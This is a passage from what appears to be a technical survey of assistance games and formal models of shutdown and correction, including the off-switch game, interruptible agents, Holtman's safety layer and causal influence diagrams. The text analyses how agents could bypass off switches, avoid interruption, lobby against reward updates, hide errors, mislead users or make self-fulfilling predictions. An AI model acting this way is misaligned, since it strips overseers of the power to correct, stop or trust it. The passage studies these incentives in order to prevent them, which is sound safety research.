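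Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, because just 11% of the values fall in that range. But the example is enough to prove Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem that acting as an expert is not always the best response to a robot that expects an expert. They also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose a route to teach the robot also visited other good areas, and the robot did significantly better afterwards.

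### The coordinator

Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than solving a POMDP. Agents with a common reward but separate observations form a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Solving one is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a 2013 method from Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues. It replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything both of them see but does not know $\theta$. Each step then goes as follows.

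1. The coordinator looks at the current state and at its belief $b$ about $\theta$.
2. It gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule $\delta$, which lists an action for every possible value of $\theta$.
3. The human looks up the true $\theta$ in the rule and takes that action, $a^{\mathbf{H}}$.
4. The coordinator sees the action and rules out every $\theta$ for which the rule lists a different one.

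For the last step, Bayes' rule reduces to

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^{\mathbf{H}}],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see part of the state, so it faces a POMDP. Each state of this POMDP combines a world state with a reward parameter, so there are $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same sum of rewards. The state doesn't need to include the players' private histories, as it would in a general Dec-POMDP, because the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start and which never changes.

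A corollary is that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human's depend only on those two and $\theta$. The robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its belief. The human has to keep track of that belief to avoid teaching the robot what it already knows. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and $\theta$, which is more than the corollary supports.

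### The price, and how to avoid most of it

The coordinator chooses a rule for the human instead of an action, and there are $|A^{\mathbf{H}}|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules. With five actions for each player and four values of $\theta$, there are $5^4 = 625$ rules. Combined with the robot's five actions, that gives 3,125 choices at every step, compared with 25 pairs of actions in the original game. With ten values of $\theta$, there would be almost 49 million choices. The number grows further when the coordinator plans ahead. If it observes only which of the five actions the human took, there are $3{,}125^6$ two-step plans, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$, before it discards any.

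Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the exponential term without losing optimality. Their method uses the fact that the human knows everything. Suppose that the robot has a plan $\sigma$: take action $a^{\mathbf{R}}$ now, and after seeing the human's action $a^{\mathbf{H}}$ continue with the plan $v(a^{\mathbf{H}})$. A human who knows $\theta$ can work out what each action would lead to and pick the best. When rewards depend only on the state and $\theta$, the value of the robot's plan is

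$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^{\mathbf{H}}} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}})\; \alpha_{v(a^{\mathbf{H}})}(s',\theta).$$

Once the plan specifies how the robot will respond to each human action, the human's best action for one value of $\theta$ does not depend on the best action for another. Four separate choices among five actions therefore replace the search through 625 rules. The planner only has to search over the robot's five actions, which reduces the number of two-step plans to $5^6 = 15{,}625$.

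Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes, the robot doesn't know which, and on each turn each of them adds an ingredient or waits. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, since each new ingredient is a new action. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

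The same change speeds up approximate methods, and one of the games Malik and colleagues solved had about $10^{10}$ states. The change also lets the modeller replace the maximum in the formula with an average over the actions of an imperfect human. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

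### Is an assistance game just a POMDP?

Every assistance game reduces to a POMDP with the same optimal value, but the reduction lets the coordinator choose the human's behaviour. Nobody can program the human, so the game adds more than notation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$.

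A modeller can also fix the human's policy in advance. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the robot's best response is then equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, called an assistance POMDP. This POMDP differs from the coordinator's and can have a different value.

| | Coordinator's POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | world state and $\theta$ | world state and $\theta$ |
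| Human's policy | part of the solution | part of the environment |
| Choices per step (five actions each, four values of $\theta$) | 3,125 | 5 |
| Office supplies | 69.27 | 69, if the human acts as a lone expert |
| User and assistant from the first section | 1 | 0.8 |

The last row needs explaining. With the user's behaviour fixed as before, so that pressing always yields "a", the assistant should ask, which reduces the pair's reward by 0.2 and leaves them with 0.8. But a coordinator would have the assistant press the user and have the user name the true wish anyway, for a reward of 1. The game allows this because the user can still say either word after being pressed. To model pressure that a user cannot resist, the modeller would have to remove "b" from the user's actions after pressing.

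This matters when reading incentives from the model. How pressure affects people depends on the human's policy. The coordinator overrides that policy, so we cannot tell from its solution whether an assistant gains by pressuring real users. The assistance POMDP keeps the human's response to pressure, but it gives the human no incentives, and so no reason to teach. The game itself keeps both players but doesn't specify how they choose their policies.

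Shah and colleagues also compared assistance with reward learning, in which a system first estimates a reward function and then maximises the estimate. The office-supplies game has this two-phase form, since the robot cannot act until the human has finished teaching. When the phases overlap, the robot can help before it knows what the human wants. In the cooking game, where the two recipes are a sandwich and a soup, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both need. It can also put off decisions that depend on $\theta$ until it has learned more.

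*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) isolates this reason to wait. The human either does nothing or communicates the whole reward function in a single turn, and the assistant knows it will eventually receive the function. Until then, the best objective balances the expected true reward against the assistant's ability to pursue a range of possible reward functions later. The paper presents this as a POMDP. The human needs no teaching strategy, since one message conveys the whole function.

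### Agreeing on what an action means

When the human and robot do coordinate, their signals can be hard for an outsider to read. In Malik and colleagues' solution to the sandwich-and-soup problem, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a lone cook's turn, but here it lets the robot infer which dish to make. With three ingredients, pairs who used such signals always made the right dish, while pairs in which the human acted as a lone expert and the robot used IRL failed up to half the time.

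Malik and colleagues then tested each kind of human with each kind of robot, using three ingredients and four recipes. A human who taught succeeded every time, even with an IRL robot that expected a rational lone expert. A rational lone expert succeeded in 74% of trials with a robot that expected teaching and in 70% with one that did not. In these simulations, the human's behaviour affected success much more than the robot's assumption about it.

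Whether people teach in this way is less certain. In a pilot study by the same team, 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot. The robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected lessons, and ten participants had technical backgrounds. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) is also somewhat encouraging, because its assistant learned in training to infer which fruit its partner wanted and could still do so when a person took the partner's place.

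Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the two players can work out the same signals independently. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot does. A lone expert who wants A always builds at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to build in either place. If the robot's initial belief in A is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

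$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below 1/3. In that case, the robot places its block on top and completes B. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes B. A human who wants A cannot prevent this, no matter how flawlessly the robot expects experts to act.

The solution is that a human who wants B always builds on top, so a block at the side can only mean A. The human loses nothing by doing this, because B needs a block in both places. To find such signals, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute how a robot would respond to a lone expert, then how a human should act towards that robot, and then how a robot should interpret that human. The robot in the first step has to make occasional mistakes. Otherwise, a human who wants A would end up with B whichever signal they gave, and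 would have no reason to prefer one. With mistakes, building at the side gives them a slightly better chance of getting A.

They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair if each goal has its own signals and signalling never reduces the reward. The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A^{\mathbf{H}}| \times |A^{\mathbf{R}}|$, which is 100 with five actions each and four parameters. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the human can correct its belief in one move. Their example does not involve shutdown, which the off-switch game covers. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because a human with $\theta = 0.49$ gives up a little reward to signal, and three actions cannot distinguish every value of $\theta$.

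Players who meet repeatedly could also learn to coordinate, whereas the 2016 reduction assumes a pair that is already coordinated. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. It defines assistance regret as the difference between what the pair earn over all their rounds and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

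All of this assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, the human chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the rewards, while the robot sees the choices but not the rewards. The human's private information grows with every round, so a coordinator would have to keep track of more than a fixed $\theta$.

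### When the players see different things

The 2016 game also assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give each player separate observations and ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what the human sees. Because both players may now have private histories, the reduction to a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states no longer works in general, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard.

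Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for example by blurring the first. They call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities.

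An assistant that shares the human's goal often does best by being open. In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. Without a log, the human does best not to run it, for a score of 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked, for an average score of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own errors. Leon Lang and colleagues showed that training on human feedback, by contrast, can give an assistant a reason to hide error messages.

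A small change to the example reverses the result. Ten versions of CUDA exist, the human sees a list of those available, and only the assistant knows which work with the other software. The assistant cannot send messages, but it can delete entries from the list. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions, even though each deletion counts as interference. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information or has an unlimited communication channel to the human. They doubt that communication removes the need for interference in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

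If the human knows the policy behind the deletions, they can tell from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which they could not tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. This extends a classic result that extra information never makes a single decision maker's best decision worse.

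The proof assumes that the human plays optimally, and interference can return when the human does not. Suppose an assistant needs to know whether its user prefers machines with strong graphics chips, but the user is choosing between two machines that both lack one. An optimal pair could agree that choosing the first machine means yes. A real user would pick the better machine, so the assistant's best response is to misrepresent one of the options and see what the user chooses. The assistant has no reason to do this if the user can state the preference.

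Human error is another reason. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$ who reads the summary chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user makes many mistakes when the difference is only 1 and gets 3.86 on average, so the assistant should show the summary. This result depends heavily on the error model's assumption that people choose more carefully when more is at stake.

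Emmons and colleagues also ran experiments with a shopping game, in which the human and the assistant each know something about the products and the assistant can hide some of them from the human. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. Withholding information therefore does not prove that a system's goals differ from the user's. One also has to know what the system could see and whether it had another way to communicate what it saw.

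### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, far fewer than there are in their Minecraft house-building game. The players build in a grid of $11 \times 10 \times 10$ cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air, and only the human sees the plan. They receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

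Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and solved the resulting assistance POMDP. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house it was helping to build were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search through possible moves. The search depends on the outcome and reward of each move, and in an assistance POMDP both depend on the hidden $\theta$. The network in AssistanceZero therefore has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action, and a prediction of $\theta$. The prediction of $\theta$ gives a probability for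 each block type in each of the 1,100 cells. This is a factored belief, as described in the previous section, so it avoids a separate probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 runs with new houses and a simulated human trained to imitate real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
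| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage came from how the assistant had learned. The best PPO variant improved partly because its objective was changed to reward the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

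The result also depends on the fixed human model. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning. With that simulated human, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced it only to 241.

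Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When a player removed one wrong block, the assistant would remove similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full training on human feedback, which they considered hard to apply because a rater can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

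They propose the same approach for chatbots. Messages would be the actions, a description of the user's task would be $\theta$, and a second language model would simulate the user. A third model, given this description, would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly unless it also fooled the judge.

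## From 2016: the incentive to allow shutdown, in each formalism

Shutdown is a useful test for the formalisms because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid it. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even a robot with no interest in its own survival would do better to keep people away from the switch. Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. Attempts to formalise it have since reached different conclusions, largely because they model the person at the switch differently.

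### Interruptible agents in an MDP

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns 0 for the trip. Ignoring the time spent going out, a trip is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore stay indoors, although the designer considers the outdoor job more important.

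Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as an event in its environment. In an MDP, the agent then follows

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy that an interruption imposes, such as standing still. $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, specifies where interruptions start. The factor $\theta_t$ rises towards 1 over time but keeps interruptions from being certain, so that the agent can still explore. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, from wherever the interruptions have left the agent, it eventually does as well as the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again.

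An agent that plans around its interruptions can fail this test. Suppose there are two states. In the first, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, while $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, $a$ also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and no interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth 2 and always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, always choosing $a$ is worth at most 1.75. The planner therefore takes $b$ and never enters the second state, where it could be interrupted. A safely interruptible agent learns to take $a$. Some learning algorithms are safely interruptible without modification, as a later section explains.

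The definition assumes that the reward function is correct, and it doesn't model how likely the operator is to press the button. $\theta_t$ and $I$ determine only what happens after the press. An agent that ignores future interruptions gains nothing by preventing them, but it also has no reason to welcome or prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a robot with a scheduled interruption every night should put its work in order first, and that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

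### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a robot to leave its off switch alone. Their robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

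A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring yields $\max(U, 0)$. Suppose $U$ is 2 or −1.5 with equal probability.

| Value of $U$ | Act | Stop | Defer to a rational human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| average | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, deferring is at least as good as acting and at least as good as stopping. Its average must therefore be at least as high as theirs, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the rows:

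$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The inequality is strict if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns the sign of $U$ from the human's decision.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Deferring yields

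$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac12 \cdot 1.5\,\varepsilon = 1 - 1.75\,\varepsilon,$$

which falls below the 0.25 from acting once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.43. The kind of error matters too. A human who sometimes allows bad actions but never stops good ones gives the robot no reason to bypass the switch, because acting at once would let every bad action through.

A confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it puts a probability of 0.95 on $U = 2$, acting is worth 1.825 and deferring is worth $1.9 - 1.975\,\varepsilon$, so an error rate of 4% is already too high. For a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

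$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^{\mathbf{H}}}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi^{\mathbf{H}}(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human's choice responds to $U$. The second is the loss that the robot would expect if the switch were pressed at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

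In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore have reason not to make robots as unsure as possible. Deference is also sometimes undesirable. The same researchers give the example of a self-driving car that should not let its passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, switch it off.

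### The game in the other notations

As a flat MDP, the example has three rewards, 0.25 for acting, 0 for stopping and 1 for deferring. These give the right policy but don't show why deferring is best, since the 1 could equally be a bonus for asking permission. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recovers the off-switch game on an MDP with three states, where the incentive to permit oversight comes from learned rewards, not from uncertainty about what the human wants.

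A modeller can also easily get the MDP wrong by replacing the uncertain reward with its average. In an ordinary MDP, this doesn't change the best policy, because the agent never learns more about the reward. Here it would give the action a fixed value of 0.25. The human presses the switch half the time, so deferring would appear to be worth 0.125, and the robot would act. Averaging removes the connection between the press and $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about treating the human as a chance node that ignores $U$, in which case deferring never beats the better of the other two options.

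A POMDP avoids this error if $U$ is part of the hidden state and the human's response depends on it. Deferring is then worth 1 again. The incentive therefore requires a person whose choice depends on something the robot cannot see, but that person doesn't have to be modeled as a second player. In a causal influence diagram, this dependence appears as an arrow from the human's preferences to the press.

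The connection between the press and $U$ also explains why another result seems to contradict the off-switch game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers the reverse, it will try to cause one. In the off-switch game, disabling the switch also changes the expected value of $U$ when there is no press, from 2 with a rational human in charge to 0.25 with the switch disabled.

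An assistance game can also model both kinds of interference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, and the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. The paper requires the robot to do neither and still pursue its objectives effectively while it is running.

### When the robot's reward function is wrong

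Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch theorem assumes a correctly built robot. In his example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human gets −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

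Adding a shutdown option after the first step of the risky action doesn't help. Shutdown is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing. Its belief contains no case in which shutdown would be better, so it treats the instruction as a mistake.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the robot is hard-coded to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation. This earns 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route around the state where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down as well. Setting the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing solves the problem if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if the detour slightly increases it, for example because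 the robot can reuse the button's parts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, and advise designers to represent its uncertainty accurately. Carey considers this too demanding, because the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. He prefers a system whose obedience depends on one small, verified module. The theorem still holds, but his example weakens it as a safety argument, because people need a shutdown button most when other precautions have failed.

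### When both sides have private information

A correctly built robot may also bypass a rational human if each knows something that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The human knows whether the old or new version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

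| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then earn 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and defers only with new code. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average becomes $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. Under this policy, the human can infer that the code is new whenever the assistant defers.

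Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make all the decisions without loss. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

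Communication partly solves this problem. If the assistant can tell the human which type of code it has, the human can make the right decision in all four cases. The pair then earn 2, and the assistant can always defer. This works whenever the assistant can report everything it observes. But if it can report only part of what it observes, a single extra message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. The designer therefore cannot assume that raising the shared payoff also preserves human control.

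### Causal definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control separately from payoff. They use a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which is a causal influence diagram with a function for every non-decision node and a distribution over background noise. It contains the path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

$D_1$ is what the agent does before the human gives an instruction. $H$ is the instruction, with 0 meaning "shut down", and $D_2$ is the agent's response. $S$ is 0 if the agent and any subagents it has created really shut down, and $U$ is the human's utility. The human is a chance node, and the modeller can give it any policy. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

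| Condition | Definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| obedience | $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$ | ignoring a request, or being unable to comply |
| vigilance | the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it has higher expected utility than continuing | hiding problems or talking the human out of a request |
| caution | $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$ | making shutdown too costly to request |

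Here $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ sets the instruction to "shut down" by intervention, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if we force a shutdown. Obedience therefore covers requests that the human would never make. Without the intervention, an agent that made sure nobody asked it to shut down would count as obedient.

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The converse is false, as the off-switch example shows. If the human errs half the time, a robot that bypasses the switch gives an expected utility of 0.25, but it is disobedient. If the human errs 10% of the time, a robot that defers gives an expected utility of 0.825, but the human is not vigilant because they let some bad actions through. A human who presses the switch too often would still count as vigilant.

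The off-switch game cannot express some of these differences. Its switch always works once the robot has deferred, so the game has no subagents that keep running after shutdown. Shutdown is always worth 0, so the robot cannot make itself indispensable. The human knows $U$, so the robot cannot mislead them about it.

Carey and Everitt also distinguish obeying people from giving them what they want. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what it was told. It shuts down whenever it should, which makes it "shutdown aligned". But if the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, its expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Obedience by the system and vigilance by the human are together equivalent to protection against such changes, provided the changes don't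 make the human less vigilant.

These definitions are hard to satisfy. Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as making the agent explain its plans or favour reversible actions, but vigilance with probability 1 is difficult to achieve.

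### Holtman's safety layer and its diagram

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, considers a more general kind of correction, in which people can upload a new reward function while the agent is running. One possible upload makes the agent switch itself off. The state of his MDP is a triple $(i, p, x)$: the current reward function $i$, the one from the previous step $p$, and the rest of the world $x$. At each step, the agent receives

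$$i(x, x') + V^*_{p}(i,p,x) - V^*_{i}(i,p,x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state of the rest of the world and $V^*_{p}$ is the best expected return from here if $p$ stayed in force for ever. If nobody has uploaded anything, $i$ equals $p$ and the last two terms cancel. Suppose instead that the agent could earn 40 under the old function and 15 under the new one. The update then brings compensation of 25, so the total is 40 with or without it.

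Holtman proves that the agent always chooses the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads. The proof of indifference assumes that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

He uses a simulated car factory to compare the agent with a baseline that lacks the compensation. At first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people upload a function that makes a petrol car worth −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of one kind, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the upload. The baseline agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it prevented the upload for all 25 steps. The agent with the safety layer never lobbied.

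In a second simulation, people who see petrol cars still coming out after the upload eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol-car equipment. The agent with the safety layer now lobbies when its influence is moderate, but not when its influence is weak or strong. Its compensation depends on an imagined future in which it keeps making petrol cars after the upload and people attack. Delaying the upload postpones that imagined attack. The indifference theorem still holds in this simulation, so it does not rule out every reason to manipulate people.

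Holtman also drew a causal influence diagram of the agent. At each step, it has one node each for the input signals, the rest of the world, the decision and the reward. He reports that the same diagram also fits the baseline agent perfectly, and in 2020 he was still looking for one that would show the difference between the two agents.

The two agents share a diagram because their rewards depend on the same nodes. The diagram doesn't show the compensation, which is part of the function at the reward node, because arrows show only which inputs a function has. A path runs from the agent's actions through the input signals to its reward, so the path rule permits an incentive to influence uploads for both agents. For the agent with the safety layer, the effects along that path cancel, but only the function shows this.

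Adding detail to the graph would not solve the problem. If $i$ and $p$ had separate nodes, the graph for the agent with the safety layer would have an extra arrow from $p$ to the reward. But the arrow would be the same if a programmer had reversed the sign of the compensation. In the example above, that reversal would double the loss from the update and strengthen the incentive to lobby.

Carey and Everitt use arrows to show a related form of indifference. Their diagram has a second row of nodes for the situation that the agent's objective refers to. The instruction in that row is fixed from outside, and the reward depends on that row, so no path leads from the agent's first decision through the instruction to its reward.

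Holtman's first property suggests a similar diagram for his agent, with the current reward function held fixed. The path from the uploaded function to the reward would disappear. In the second car factory, however, a path would remain from lobbying, through people's decisions and then the attack, to the number of petrol cars built.

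## 2019: reward learning and assistance drawn as causal influence diagrams

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to tie an AI system's objective to what people want, mostly in different notations. To compare them, Everitt and colleagues redrew the best-known ones in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Their thirteen diagrams cover ordinary reinforcement learning, reward modelling, assistance games and several kinds of question-answering system. The diagrams show what each system controls, what information it has and what it maximises, but leave out its training algorithm.

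The question-answering systems are the simplest. Suppose a system predicts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. If nobody acts on the predictions, no arrow runs from the answer to the price, so the system cannot gain reward by influencing the price. If traders read the predictions, the diagram gains that arrow, and a path runs from the answer through the price to the reward. The system might then predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, because such a prediction, if trusted, could bankrupt the company and so come true.

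Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the path again. Its reward depends on how accurate the answer would have been if nobody had read it. The diagram therefore has two copies of the price, one for the actual world and one for a world without readers. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward, and the answer does not affect that copy.

### Reward modelling and assistance, arrow by arrow

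In reward modelling, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, such as ratings or demonstrations. A model learns from this feedback how much reward to give, and the agent maximises the model's output. The feedback and the reward at step $i$ are

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i;\, \Theta^{\mathbf{H}}), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1}).$$

Here $\Theta^{\mathbf{H}}$ stands for the user's preferences, $G$ for the process that produces feedback from those preferences and the agent's past behaviour, and $M$ for the reward model. In the assistance game, a human action $A^{\mathbf{H}}_i$ replaces the feedback.

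Both diagrams start from the unrolled MDP and differ in what they add.

| Arrow | Reward modelling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| preferences → feedback or human action | yes | yes, as an information link |
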